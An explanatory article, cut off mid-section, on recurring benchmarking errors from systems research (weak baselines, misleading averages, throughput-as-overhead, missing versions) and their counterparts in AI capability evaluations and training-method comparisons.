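# Benchmarking errors from computer systems research that recur in AI capability evaluations

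## What a benchmark comparison consists of

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Computer engineers have used benchmarks since the 1970s to find out which machine or compiler is faster, and AI developers now use them to find out which model fixes more software bugs or answers more medical questions correctly. Companies use the results to choose servers, researchers cite them as evidence for the improvements they publish, and government institutes use them to judge whether a new model could help someone break into a computer network.

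A benchmark result can mislead even if every recorded number is correct. The rival system may be old, the tests may favor one side, or the average may hide the results of individual tests. Computer systems researchers, who build and measure processors, compilers, operating systems and networks, have argued about such errors in print since at least the 1980s. The operating-systems researcher Gernot Heiser keeps a list of them in *Systems Benchmarking Crimes*. AI evaluations have most of the same parts as systems benchmarks, so comparisons can go wrong in most of the same places.

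### A systems benchmark taken apart

Weicker (2002), in *Benchmarking*, describes a benchmark as a standardized program that people run on different computers to compare them fairly. The definition also includes input data and a document of run rules, which specifies how to take the measurement. Kounev (2021) defines a benchmark more broadly as a tool coupled with a methodology, a definition that covers reliability and security as well as speed.

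A current example is SPEC CPU 2026, which the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation released on May 5 (SPEC, 2026). It is the latest in a line of benchmarks that server buyers have consulted for 37 years. Its workload, the work the computer has to do, consists of 52 programs in four suites, most of them from real applications, including a chess engine, a C compiler and an ocean model. The machine, or system under test, is whatever computer the tester wants to measure. The programs are designed to exercise the processor, memory and compiler together, so a score depends on all three.

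Configuration covers the tester's choices about how the machine does the work. SPEC ships the programs as source code, which the tester has to compile into machine instructions. Compilers offer many settings, and some produce much faster programs than others. SPEC therefore allows a "base" score for a fairly simple build and a "peak" score for testers willing to put more effort into tuning.

The metric turns performance into a number. SPEC scores a machine on each program by dividing its reference machine's time by the tested machine's time. On a program that plays the board game Othello, the reference machine took 37,556 seconds and a newer machine in SPEC's worked example took 2,956.313 seconds, which gives a score of 12.70. Testers run the whole suite three times and use the median for each program, or run it twice and use the slower result. The summary figure is an average over all the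 programs in a suite. SPEC has long advised readers to look at all the numbers, but Weicker observes that customers rarely look past the overall one.

A comparator is whatever a system is compared with. The reference machine, a Lenovo server with a processor from 2019, is only a yardstick; a buyer's comparator is the other computer on the shortlist. In a research paper, the most informative comparator is often the baseline, which lacks the new part, because the difference shows what that part adds. Heiser's example is virtualization, which lets several operating systems share one machine. A paper that compares two virtualization systems only with each other leaves out the baseline, which is the same machine without virtualization. The reader then cannot see the overhead, meaning the extra time, memory or computing an added feature uses and any function lost by adding it. A comparator is weak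 if it is outdated, badly configured, faulty or given less effort than the system it is compared with.

SPEC also checks the programs' output, because a compiler may skip any work that doesn't affect what a program prints. If a test program runs a loop a billion times and prints nothing, an optimizing compiler can delete the loop, which makes the machine appear much faster. The apparent speedup is a measurement artifact, a difference in scores caused by the method of measurement rather than the thing measured.

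### An AI capability evaluation taken apart

A capability evaluation is a test meant to show what an AI model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists the elements such a test may have, including the task, the exact version of the system, the settings, the judge and the baseline. For example, in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from two companies on five benchmarks and used earlier data for two more. One of the five, TerminalBench, supplied 86 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer.

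The model version takes the place of the machine. A family name like "GPT-5" does not identify the version, because the study included GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, each with a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. The researchers ran each model in the same scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an "agent" is always a test of the model and scaffold together. On a popular benchmark of software repairs, changing only the scaffold made a difference of up to 11% for one model and 15% for another, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*.

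Each attempt also had a token budget, a limit on how much text the model could read and write. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. On TerminalBench the limit was 10 million tokens, including the model's intermediate reasoning. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes what agent benchmarks measure as a product of model, scaffold and token budget. A score reported with only the model's name omits the scaffold and the token budget.

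The grader determines whether an attempt succeeded. On TerminalBench, it is a set of automatic software tests. On a benchmark of medical conversations in the same study, a second AI model awarded points according to criteria written by doctors. SPEC CPU bases its score on running time and checks a program's output only to determine whether that time is valid. In most AI evaluations, the grader's results are the score, so a faulty grader distorts the score more directly than a faulty output check does in a speed test.

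Evaluators usually report the share of tasks solved. Pass@1 counts one attempt per task, while pass@k credits a task if at least one of k attempts succeeds. The choice can change the score substantially. A model that succeeds on 75% of its independent attempts at a task has a pass@1 of 75% and a pass@3 of about 98%, but it will succeed in all three attempts only about 42% of the time.

| Part | SPEC CPU 2026 | TerminalBench, as McFadyen and colleagues ran it |
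|---|---|---|
| Work to do | 52 programs in four suites | 86 command-line tasks |
| System under test | Processor, memory and compiler | A named model version |
| Configuration | Compiler settings, number of copies or threads | Scaffold, prompts, token budget, reasoning setting |
| Check on the result | Validation of the output | Automatic tests, which also produce the score |
| Metric | Time relative to a reference machine | Success or failure |
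| Comparator | Another computer's score | Earlier and rival models |
| Summary figure | Geometric mean of ratios | Average success over tasks and attempts |

The AI counterpart of tuning is elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, training or more computing power. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies that test AI, warns that poor elicitation can make a model look less able than it is. According to NAAIMES, how far to standardize prompts depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Evaluators should hold prompts constant if they want to know whether a particular prompt suits one model better than another, but should look for the conditions that suit each model if they want to know what it is capable of, because a model that fails with an unsuitable prompt may succeed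 with a better one. SPEC's base and peak scores serve roughly the same two purposes, but SPEC has written rules for each, while AI evaluators often publish one score from a setup they chose themselves.

AI evaluations can also compare models with people. A human baseline on the same tasks helps show whether a score of 10% is poor or impressive. A safety mitigation is a measure added to a model or its surroundings to prevent harmful behavior or use. Its natural baseline is the same model without the mitigation, and its overhead includes over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests.

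### Averaging ratios

Even comparing two numbers can lead to errors when one is the baseline for the other. An overhead that rises from 6% to 13% has risen by seven percentage points, but it has also more than doubled. If running time falls from 60 seconds to 45, the reduction is 25%, because the old time is the baseline. Dividing the 15-second difference by the new time instead gives 33%, which Heiser has seen authors report as how much slower the old system was.

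Comparing systems is harder with several programs, because averaging the ratios of their running times can give contradictory results. Suppose system A takes 10 seconds on one program and 100 on another, while system B takes 20 and 50. Dividing B's times by A's gives ratios of 2 and 0.5, whose arithmetic mean is 1.25, so B looks 25% slower than A. Dividing A's times by B's gives 0.5 and 2, which also average 1.25, so A looks 25% slower than B.

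The arithmetic mean goes wrong here because a doubling adds 1 to a ratio and a halving subtracts only 0.5, so the two do not cancel. The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of the n ratios. For A and B, it is the square root of 2 × 0.5, which is 1 whichever system is in the denominator. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, recommended it for normalized results, which are results divided by those of a reference system. The geometric mean of a set of ratios equals the ratio of the geometric means, so the reference system's times cancel out when a reader compares two other systems. SPEC can therefore state that a different reference machine would not change the relative standing of any two computers.

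Although A and B tie, running both programs one after the other takes 110 seconds with A and 70 with B, so B finishes 40 seconds sooner.

Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied to Fleming and Wallace on this point. In his example, one computer takes 1 and 1,000 seconds on two programs and another takes 10 and 100. Their geometric means are equal, although the second computer finishes both programs in 110 seconds and the first takes 1,001. Smith also used a table from Fleming and Wallace's article to show that the processor with the best geometric mean was the slowest by weighted average time. He wrote that the geometric mean is consistent, but "consistently wrong". He recommends adding up the times first and dividing by a reference afterwards, if at all.

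The two sides use averages for different purposes, and Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, recommends a different summary for each. Total time is better when the programs run in sequence and in the proportions in which someone will use them, because a second saved in any program is then worth the same. The geometric mean is better for a collection of unrelated programs whose running times don't indicate their importance. On one server, a program from SPEC's 2017 suite ran for 503 seconds and another for 113, and Nematallah sees no reason to treat the first as 4.5 times as important. This seems the right way to settle the dispute, though it requires authors to state which case applies to their benchmark.

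Most AI scores avoid the problem, because a share of tasks solved is a plain average of ones and zeros. The problem arises when the task is to make software run faster. On *Accelerate Bench* (2026), the model Hy4-Preview has the highest geometric mean speedup, 2.13 times, but GPT-6 Astra leads on the benchmark's main score, which gives the same ranking as a harmonic mean with failed and slower attempts counted as no change. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026), a study of how fast repaired software runs, uses the geometric mean on the grounds that the existing fix is one solution among equals, so there is no special reason to use it as the denominator.

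### Random error, bias and intent

Random error is one of two ways a score can be wrong. It scatters results in both directions and tends to average out over repeated runs. Epoch AI tried different prompts and settings with one model on GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 multiple-choice questions, and got average scores from 74% to 80%, a difference of about 12 questions. Scores varied about as much when nothing in the setup changed, so the difference may not be an effect of the prompts and settings. The standard error measures the likely size of this scatter.

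Bias shifts results in one direction, and repetition does not remove it. Epoch AI also tested openly available models through the companies that host them. Some hosts rejected requests because they had received too many, and for this experiment Epoch AI counted each request that kept failing as a wrong answer. This lowered the model's score for a reason unrelated to its knowledge. More runs through the same host would have produced the same low score with greater apparent precision. A weak comparator also creates bias, since it makes the new system look better than it should in every run.

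Bias in this sense can come from an honest mistake, which the authors did not notice or did not understand, or from cheating, which means arranging or reporting a comparison in order to mislead. Critics in the systems literature mostly allege honest mistakes. Fleming and Wallace write of "mistaken conclusions" in their abstract, and SPEC presents its table of common benchmarking errors, all drawn from real examples, as difficulties to avoid. Heiser calls benchmarking errors "crimes" but considers incompetence just as likely as intent. He found a published paper that used his own system as the competitor without describing how it was run. He suspects that the setup was wrong, perhaps because the authors left on debugging features that the standard release switched on and that slow the system down massively. He reserves "cheating" for a few practices, such as moving part of the work to a spare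 processor core and leaving that core out of the reported processor use.

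## Fifty security papers checked for 22 benchmarking errors

Heiser (2009) already used the word "crime" in his lecture slides, where he called running only part of a suite the most frequent crime involving SPEC's benchmarks. In 2010 he put a longer list on the web, drawn from papers he had reviewed or read. The list explained what was wrong with each practice, but Heiser had not counted how often the practices occurred and offered only occasional guesses.

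Erik van der Kouwe and researchers from VUSec, a systems security group at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, worked with Heiser to adapt his list to security research and check 50 published papers against it, including some of their own. Several conferences rejected the result, according to VUSec's *Technical report* (2018), so van der Kouwe, Andriesse and colleagues (2018) posted it online as *Benchmarking Crimes*. In 2019 a European security conference accepted a version, *SoK* (2019), by van der Kouwe, Heiser and colleagues, which replaced "crimes" with "flaws". VUSec's *Benchmarking Crimes*, the project's web page, explains that the change was meant to avoid implying that people benchmark badly on purpose. Heiser thinks the study had "triggered some sore points". He kept "crimes" on his own page but rearranged his list to match the survey's.

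### The 22 errors

Van der Kouwe and colleagues start from four requirements for an evaluation. It is complete if it tests everything the authors claim and shows any harm the new system does. It is relevant if readers can learn something meaningful about the system from the results, and sound if the numbers measure what the authors intend with reasonable accuracy. It is reproducible if the paper contains enough information for someone else to build the system and repeat the tests.

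The table lists each error with the requirement it mainly violates. An asterisk marks the eight errors that the authors call high-impact, because they almost always threaten the usefulness of the evaluation. The last column combines papers that clearly had the error with papers that gave too little detail to rule it out. Its denominator excludes papers in which the error could not occur.

| Group | Error | Requirement | Papers |
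|---|---|---|---|
| A. Selective testing | A1* Leaving out tests of operations that the new system may slow down | Completeness | 17 of 50 |
| | A2 Running part of a benchmark suite without good reason and presenting the result as an overall figure | Completeness, relevance | 29 of 42 |
| | A3 Testing too narrow a range of settings, such as the number of users | Completeness | 8 of 48 |
| B. Handling of results | B1 Presenting tests of single operations as overall performance | Relevance | 6 of 24 |
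| | B2* Treating a loss of throughput as the overhead, although the processor had idle time | Soundness | 18 of 43 |
| | B3 Miscalculating overhead, for example by confusing percentages with percentage points | Soundness | 11 of 50 |
| | B4 Giving averages without any indication of how much the measurements vary | Completeness | 40 of 50 |
| | B5 Averaging overhead ratios with anything but the geometric mean | Soundness | 14 of 29 |
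| C. Wrong benchmarks | C1* Measuring a simplified or simulated system instead of the real one | Soundness | 5 of 50 |
| | C2* Using a benchmark that cannot reveal the expected overhead | Relevance | 10 of 50 |
| | C3 Testing a system on data that also served to tune or train it | Relevance | 4 of 5 |
| D. Comparisons | D1* Using an unsuitable baseline or none | Relevance | 17 of 50 |
| | D2 Comparing a system only with the authors' own earlier work | Relevance | 2 of 15 |
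| | D3* Treating competitors unfairly, for example by configuring them badly | Relevance | 6 of 15 |
| E. Omissions | E1* Claiming a contribution without testing it | Completeness | 6 of 50 |
| | E2 Measuring running time but not memory or other likely costs | Completeness | 23 of 50 |
| | E3 Not counting false alarms or missed attacks | Completeness | 6 of 19 |
| | E4 Testing the parts of a system only in combination | Completeness | 4 of 25 |
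| F. Missing information | F1 Not specifying the hardware | Reproducibility | 11 of 50 |
| | F2 Not specifying software versions | Reproducibility | 12 of 50 |
| | F3* Giving a suite's overall score without the individual results | Completeness | 7 of 38 |
| | F4 Giving only ratios of overheads, without the overheads themselves | Completeness | 0 of 48 |

Most of the 22 errors come from Heiser's page, which illustrates A3, for instance, with a database graph that ends just before the system can no longer handle more clients. Group E is the main addition. The definition of B5 follows Fleming and Wallace in the dispute over averages, so a reader who agrees with Smith that total time matters more would reject some of the 14 cases counted under B5. The people who checked the papers did accept an arithmetic mean of absolute overheads in one paper.

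### Why a 10% loss of throughput can be an 85% overhead

B2, the least obvious of the high-impact errors, is treating a percentage drop in throughput, the amount of work a system completes per second, as the percentage of overhead. For example, if a modified network stack (the software that handles a computer's incoming and outgoing data) processes 10% less data per second than the original, it is an error to conclude from this alone that the overhead is 10%.

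Whether this is right depends on how busy the processor was. In Heiser's example, the original software kept the processor 60% busy, and the modified software keeps it 100% busy. Dividing processor load by throughput gives the processor time used per unit of data. If throughput fell from 100 units to 90, that figure rose from 60/100, or 0.60, to 100/90, or about 1.11. Each unit of data therefore takes about 85% more processor time than before.

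Most of the extra work ran in the 40% of processor time that had been idle, and throughput fell only once no idle time was left. On a lightly loaded server, throughput might not fall at all. If processor load rises from 10% to 30% and the server still answers every request on time, each request takes three times as much processor time, but measured throughput is unchanged. The owner will notice the difference when they try to run something else on the same machine. If the processor had been fully busy from the start, Heiser would accept "10% overhead" as a fair description, although processor time per unit of work would rise by 11%.

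Throughput can also understate an increase in delay, because networks tolerate a fair amount of delay. If a change doubles the delay and lowers throughput by 10%, the 10% is again a poor measure of the change's effect.

Heiser guesses that about a tenth of the papers he reviews contain this error. It was more common in the survey, where 16 of the 43 papers it could apply to clearly had it and two more had too little detail to tell. Fifteen of the 16 used a benchmark that didn't clearly keep the processor busy and took no precautions against idle time, and the other calculated overhead from delay. Van der Kouwe and colleagues think all 16 probably understated the overhead, but they couldn't calculate by how much because the papers didn't include the processor load.

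### How two readers judged the papers

Van der Kouwe and colleagues drew their sample from the four leading security conferences: USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, CCS and NDSS. They took every eligible paper on defenses that protect running software against attacks and might slow it down. They considered only defenses that modify existing software, because the unmodified software then provides a natural baseline. This gave them 16 papers from 2010, the year of Heiser's web page, and 34 from 2015, by which time authors could have taken it into account.

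Two people independently classified each paper for each error as correct, flawed, underspecified or not applicable. They used only the text of the paper, which put them in roughly the position of a conference reviewer. They disagreed on 8 of the 50 papers and settled each disagreement by discussion. In two of the eight, one of them had missed an error. The other disagreements were about the extent of an error that both had found.

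The readers tried to be lenient. None of the eighteen papers that used SPEC CPU ran its Fortran programs, which the readers excused because the prototypes worked only with C and C++. They did not excuse four papers that dropped other programs without saying so, or two that mixed programs from the 2000 and 2006 versions of the suite. The choice of programs can matter a great deal because the overhead of a single defense often differed by a factor of ten or more from one program to another.

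### What they found

The papers averaged 5.0 errors each, and only one had none. These figures include underspecified cases; clear errors alone averaged 4.6. The two most common errors were B4 (not indicating how much the measurements vary) and A2 (using part of a benchmark suite without justification). B4 appeared in 80% of the papers to which it could apply, and A2 in 69%.

Only one of the 50 papers was free of errors, but this is less damning than it sounds, because with a long checklist most papers can have at least one error even if each error is uncommon. About 17 of the 22 errors could apply to an average paper. If each of those occurred independently in just 10% of papers, about 83% of papers would have at least one. The rates for individual errors are therefore more informative than the number of error-free papers.

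B4, the most widespread error, is also one of the milder ones. Papers could have avoided it by stating in one sentence that all standard deviations were below 1%, and van der Kouwe and colleagues expect its effect to be small where the experiment was well designed. A missing or unsuitable baseline is worse. Twelve papers clearly had this error, and five of them gave raw numbers with nothing to compare them to. Another five compared the defense with software in an unusual configuration, such as one already running inside a framework that the defense needed. The baseline then includes some of the defense's overhead, so the reported overhead is too low. In a further paper, the baseline's memory use differed by more than a factor of ten from the published figure for the same benchmark.

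Most of the serious errors worked in the authors' favor. In the survey, unsuitable benchmarks always made the overhead look smaller or the protection look better. B5, using the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean, is an exception. The researchers could calculate the geometric mean for eight papers and compare it with the arithmetic mean. The difference was under 1% in four papers. In the other four, the arithmetic mean was higher, in one case more than twice as high, which made the systems look slower than they were.

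This fits the researchers' view that most, if not all, of the errors were unintentional. They found no evidence of deliberate cheating, though they mention the pressure to keep overhead below "fairly arbitrary" thresholds such as 5%. Honest mistakes can still add up to a bias. A plausible reason is that authors look for a fault in their setup only when a result is disappointing.

The evidence on unfair treatment of competitors, probably the error that people most associate with bad benchmarking, is thin because only 15 of the 50 papers compared the new defense with another system. Four clearly treated the competitor unfairly, and two were unclear. Two of the four reported a much higher overhead for the competitor than its own developers had published, and gave no explanation. One used an unoptimized figure although the competitor's paper also contained an optimized one, and one ran the competitor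 in an unsuitable configuration. Four out of 15 is 27%, but with so few papers the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 52%. The other 35 papers were marked "not applicable", so the lack of a comparison did not count against them here.

The overall rate was 30% in both years. Readers found an error, or too little detail to rule one out, in 77 of 255 applicable cases in 2010 and 179 of 596 in 2015. The only significant change was in E1, untested claims, which fell from 6 of 16 papers (38%) to none of 34. Comparing 22 errors makes a chance finding more likely, but the p-value of 0.001 is low enough to remain significant after correcting for this.

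Other errors may also have become more or less common, because with only 16 papers from 2010, even a large shift in a single error could go undetected. Clear cases of A2 went from 4 of 9 papers to 24 of 33, and the researchers warn that differences like these might become significant in a larger sample. Popular research topics had also changed, which makes the two years harder to compare.

### How far the counts can be trusted

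Judging papers by their text alone can make results look less or more reliable than they are. An author may have measured the variation, found it tiny and left it out, in which case the paper has an error but the result is fine. A badly configured competitor may not be apparent from the text. The readers noticed two of the four unfair comparisons because the competitor's numbers differed from those in its original paper. They would have missed these mistakes if there had been no published numbers to check against.

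Outsiders cannot check the individual judgments either. The researchers list all 50 papers and explain their criteria, but they do not reveal which paper has which error, to avoid shaming anyone. Their totals are also slightly inconsistent. The counts of high-impact and other errors add up to 253, but the results by year add up to 256, which would average 5.1 per paper. None of this affects the findings.

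Van der Kouwe and colleagues acknowledge that which errors count as high-impact is a matter of opinion. High-impact errors occurred in 25% of applicable cases and the others in 33%. This may suggest that reviewers catch more of the serious errors, but the result depends on which errors are classed as high-impact. The researchers excluded A2, leaving out programs, because the omission seemed harmless in some papers, although they write that it can have a major effect. They excluded C3, testing a system on its own tuning data, because it could apply to only five papers. One of the five had clearly made this error, and three did not give enough detail to tell. The researchers predicted that C3 could become a major problem as machine learning spread.

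The papers are now more than a decade old, but *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect* (Fayolle, De Almeida Braga et al., 2026) used the same four requirements and an adapted list of 19 errors to examine 83 papers from 2014 to 2024. Those newer papers describe attacks that work out secrets, such as encryption keys, from the traces a program leaves in shared parts of a processor. They averaged 5.72 errors each, including partial ones. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier average of 5.0, because the checklist and the type of paper differ, but it gives no reason to think the problem has gone away.

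Unfair comparison was far more common here: 35 of the 52 papers that made a comparison had the error. Most of them compared their own result with a raw number from an older paper, measured on other hardware or under other conditions. Fayolle and colleagues also counted making no comparison as an error, and found it in 29 of 81 papers. They report that papers at security conferences seem to have improved since 2020, when USENIX Security began to evaluate the code and data behind its papers. They found no such trend at computer architecture conferences, but that sample is small.

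Other reviews suggest that the errors occur in more than one area of security. *A Tale of Unrealized Hope* (2023) covers 48 papers on detecting a related class of attacks with a processor's built-in event counters. It reports that 17 of them did not measure overhead, although five of those called it low, and that only three of the 48 examined it properly. In *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on his blog microkerneldude, Heiser objects to misleading statistics on the size of mathematical proofs that software is correct.

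The closest counterpart in AI research is *Chasing Shadows* (2025), by Evertz, Risse and colleagues. They examined 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 that test the security and safety of language models or use the models for security work. Two reviewers independently checked each paper for nine errors, some specific to language models. Every paper had at least one, fully or partly. The most common was the AI version of F2, not identifying the model precisely enough for anyone to repeat the experiment. It appeared in 53 papers, and none of those discussed the omission.

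Van der Kouwe and colleagues treat missing software versions as a lesser error, which makes work harder to repeat but is easy to fix. With language models it can be more serious. Evertz and colleagues repeated a published experiment on detecting hateful posts. The original paper named the model only as GPT-4, but one version of GPT-4 caught 82% of the hateful posts and another caught 41%. The prediction about C3 also seems to have come true. In 20 of the 72 papers, the model had been trained on test material for at least part of the work, or on data that would not be available in practice. In another 27 this was likely.

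### Security defenses and safety mitigations

The 50 papers are a useful precedent for AI because a security defense has to stop attacks without using too much time or memory. A sandbox, for example, confines a program so that an attacker who takes control of it can reach little else, but the checks that confine it add overhead in both time and memory. If overhead didn't matter, researchers could already prevent many attacks with established techniques, so most new work tries to provide strong protection with an overhead that users will accept. Authors therefore have to show that a defense stops attacks and that its overhead is low, and understating the overhead can make an ordinary defense look like an advance.

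Developers of AI safety mitigations must support the same two claims. A filter that blocked every request would stop all harmful ones, but nobody would want it. A mitigation's value depends on how much harm it prevents for a given amount of over-refusal, delay and extra computing. The most relevant errors in the survey (A1, D1, E2 and E3) need little rewording to apply to mitigations.

The likeness is weaker for protection than for performance overhead, because van der Kouwe and colleagues mainly examined overhead. They consider the strength of a defense even harder to measure. Two laboratories can time the same program and expect similar results, but the result of a protection test depends on which attacks the testers choose. Five of the surveyed papers tested their defense on known vulnerabilities that had not been selected systematically, four never tested whether the defense secured programs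 at all, and 6 of the 19 papers for which it mattered did not count false alarms or missed attacks. For AI models, the counterpart of overhead is the usefulness lost through a mitigation, which is also hard to measure because it has no natural unit like seconds or megabytes.

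## New methods compared with weak baselines

The survey of security papers included too few comparisons between competing defenses to show how much a weak baseline can change a result. Two papers from other areas of systems research give a better idea, because each compares published claims with strong baselines built for that paper.

### One thread against a cluster

Researchers who build software for processing very large data sets usually report how well it scales, meaning how much faster it runs as they add processor cores. McSherry, Isard and Murray (2015) objected in *Scalability! But at what COST?* that a slow system can scale very well. Suppose a job consists of 10 seconds of useful work, 90 seconds of needless bookkeeping and 1 second of coordination, and the cores can share everything except the coordination. One core takes 101 seconds and 100 cores take 2, a speedup of about 50.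 Without the bookkeeping, one core takes 11 seconds and 100 cores take 1.1. The speedup falls to 10, although 100 cores now finish the job in little more than half the time they took before.

McSherry and colleagues propose an alternative called COST, the "Configuration that Outperforms a Single Thread". A thread is a sequence of instructions that runs on one core. To find a system's COST for a particular problem, a researcher writes a competent single-threaded program, times it, and checks how many cores the system needs to be faster. If no configuration is faster, the COST is unbounded.

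McSherry and colleagues took their test problems, and many of the running times they compared against, from a 2014 comparison of systems that analyze graphs, which are networks of points joined by links. One of the graphs was Twitter's network, with about 42 million accounts and 1.5 billion links. One problem was PageRank, which ranks web pages by having each page repeatedly pass its score to the pages it links to. The other was finding connected components, the groups of accounts that links join directly or indirectly. The researchers wrote the simplest programs they could think of and ran them on a high-end laptop.

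| System | Cores | PageRank, seconds | Connected components, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spark | 128 | 857 | 1,784 |
| Giraph | 128 | 596 | 200 |
| GraphLab | 128 | 249 | 242 |
| GraphX | 128 | 419 | 251 |
| Simplest program | 1 | 300 | 153 |
| Improved program | 1 | 110 | 15 |

The simplest program beat three of the four 128-core systems on PageRank and all four on connected components. McSherry and colleagues improved the PageRank program without changing its algorithm. They held the data in memory and read the links in an order that makes better use of the processor's cache, a small, fast local memory.

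For connected components, they switched from label propagation, which the large systems use, to union-find, a standard algorithm that goes through the links once. In label propagation, each account repeatedly takes the lowest number among its neighbors until nothing changes. This fits a style of programming in which every point of the graph does its own small calculation, so it is easy to spread over many cores, but it takes far more computation than union-find.

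Against the improved PageRank program, the Naiad system had a COST of 16 cores and GraphLab had a COST of 512. GraphX never outperformed the program, so its COST was unbounded.

McSherry and colleagues call these comparisons "neither perfect nor always fair". The times come from different machines, and the 110 seconds for PageRank leave out the 179 seconds it took to rearrange the links. With those included, GraphLab would be faster for a single calculation. People may also choose a cluster because it keeps running when a machine fails. But a one-thread program is still the natural baseline for a claim about parallel computing, because without it a reader can't tell how much the other 127 cores contribute.

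### The 100-fold advantage of graphics chips

COST requires a competent baseline, which takes effort to write. Several studies had reported that graphics chips (GPUs) ran scientific programs 10 to 1,000 times as fast as ordinary processors (CPUs). *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2010), written entirely by Intel employees, compared the two kinds of chip with programs tuned for both. It used 14 small programs, a four-core Intel processor and Nvidia's GTX280 graphics chip. The graphics chip was 2.5 times as fast on average. It was more than ten times as fast on only one program, and the Intel processor was faster on two.

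One earlier study had claimed that a graphics chip could simulate flowing liquid 114 times as fast as a processor. Lee and colleagues divided the processor's work among its cores, reorganized the data in memory and used instructions that handle four numbers at once, which reduced the gap to a factor of 5. A claimed factor of 50 for pricing financial options fell to 1.8, and a claimed factor of 40 for the Fourier transform, a standard calculation in signal processing, fell to about 3. Some of the difference came from the choice of chips, since some earlier studies had compared a powerful graphics chip with a laptop processor. But many had compared carefully tuned graphics code with untuned processor code. Just using all four of the processor's cores made most of the 14 programs three to four times as fast.

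The chips' specifications give reason to doubt a factor of 114. The liquid simulation's speed depends on how quickly the chip can fetch data from memory, and the GTX280 could fetch about 4.7 times as much per second as the Intel processor. If both programs use their chips well, the graphics chip should be about five times as fast, which is what Lee and colleagues measured. A much larger factor on comparable chips suggests that the processor code is poor.

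Critics accused Intel of using a weak baseline too. According to TechSpot, Nvidia spokesman Andy Keane replied that Intel had tested Nvidia's previous generation of chips. The blogger mrb made the same complaint in *Debunking Intel's Attempt to Debunk the GPU Performance Myth*, and calculated that a newer AMD chip would be about 11 times as fast as the Intel processor and offer 16 times the performance per dollar. That calculation assumes that every program speeds up in proportion to the chip's peak arithmetic speed, but programs that spend their time waiting for memory do not. The complaint about the chip's age is sound, though, since Nvidia had released the chip Intel tested, the GTX280, two years before the paper appeared. But Intel's figures leave out the time needed to move data to the graphics chip, which makes that chip look faster than it would be in many applications.

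Vuduc, Chandramowlishwaran and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who had less at stake, reached a similarly sober view. In *On the limits of GPU acceleration* (2010), they tuned three scientific computations for both CPUs and GPUs, and described their paper as a small "wet blanket" on the enthusiasm for GPUs.

According to HotHardware's *Intel, NVIDIA Slug It Out Over CPU vs GPU Performance*, Keane also questioned whether Intel's tuning reflected how people use processors. A test of which chip is better requires tuning both programs. But a company whose programmers will never tune their processor code may care more about the untuned result, for much the same reason that SPEC publishes base scores as well as peak ones. The studies that Intel criticized had presented untuned results as if they showed which chip was better.

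### Training in two stages or in one

In AI research, the baseline is often another trained model, and researchers can train it badly without noticing. This happened in a group of papers on teaching language models to solve math problems.

Developers usually teach this in two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train an existing model on worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. At each point in a solution, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and training raises the probability of the actual next token. The loss measures how improbable the actual tokens were under the model, so a lower loss is better. In the second stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely.

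RL has a weakness on hard problems. If the model never reaches a right answer, there is no success to reinforce. SFT can supply the missing knowledge, but it teaches the model to imitate someone else's reasoning. "Mixed-policy" methods therefore combine expert solutions with the model's own attempts in a single stage (a policy, in RL, is a model's way of choosing what to do next). Five of them matter here:

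- LUFFY puts one expert solution among seven of the model's own for each problem.
- ReLIFT alternates between RL and SFT, and uses SFT for the problems that the model fails to solve.
- SRFT applies both kinds of training to every batch of problems.
- Prefix-RFT starts the model off with the beginning of an expert solution and lets it write the rest.
- HPT uses SFT on a problem if all the model's attempts fail, and RL otherwise.

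*Learning to Reason Under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan et al., 2025) introduced LUFFY and reported an average gain of more than 6.4 points over earlier RL methods on six mathematics benchmarks. *SRFT* reported an advantage of 9.0% over RL without prior fine-tuning. Both figures compare a mixed-policy method with RL alone. A developer choosing a training method also needs a comparison with the usual two-stage training, and papers on mixed-policy methods reported better results than that baseline too.

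*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech et al., 2026) found that the two-stage baseline in these papers was much too weak. One of its co-authors, the supercomputing researcher Torsten Hoefler, had earlier co-written rules for reporting performance measurements.

### Two bugs in the training software

One of the bugs was in DeepSpeed, a widely used library for training large models, and concerned how the software combines the results from many training examples. In the experiments at issue, each update of the model used a batch of 64 worked solutions. A batch often doesn't fit into a GPU's memory, so the software splits it into micro-batches and proceeds as follows:

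1. It takes a micro-batch and computes a gradient, a long list of numbers that shows how to change each of the model's parameters to lower the loss.
2. It repeats this for the other micro-batches and adds up the gradients.
3. It passes the sum to the optimizer, the part of the program that changes the parameters.

The result should be the same as if the whole batch had fitted into memory. DeepSpeed can save more GPU memory by keeping the optimizer in main memory, which requires copying the gradients there from the GPU. Because of a misplaced instruction, it copied only the first micro-batch's gradient. It still added up the others on the GPU but never passed them to the optimizer. With four micro-batches per batch, three quarters of the solutions had no effect on the model.

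The program didn't crash or print a warning, and the model still learned from the micro-batches that got through. The main symptom was that the gradients were too small overall, which is hard to notice without a correct run for comparison.

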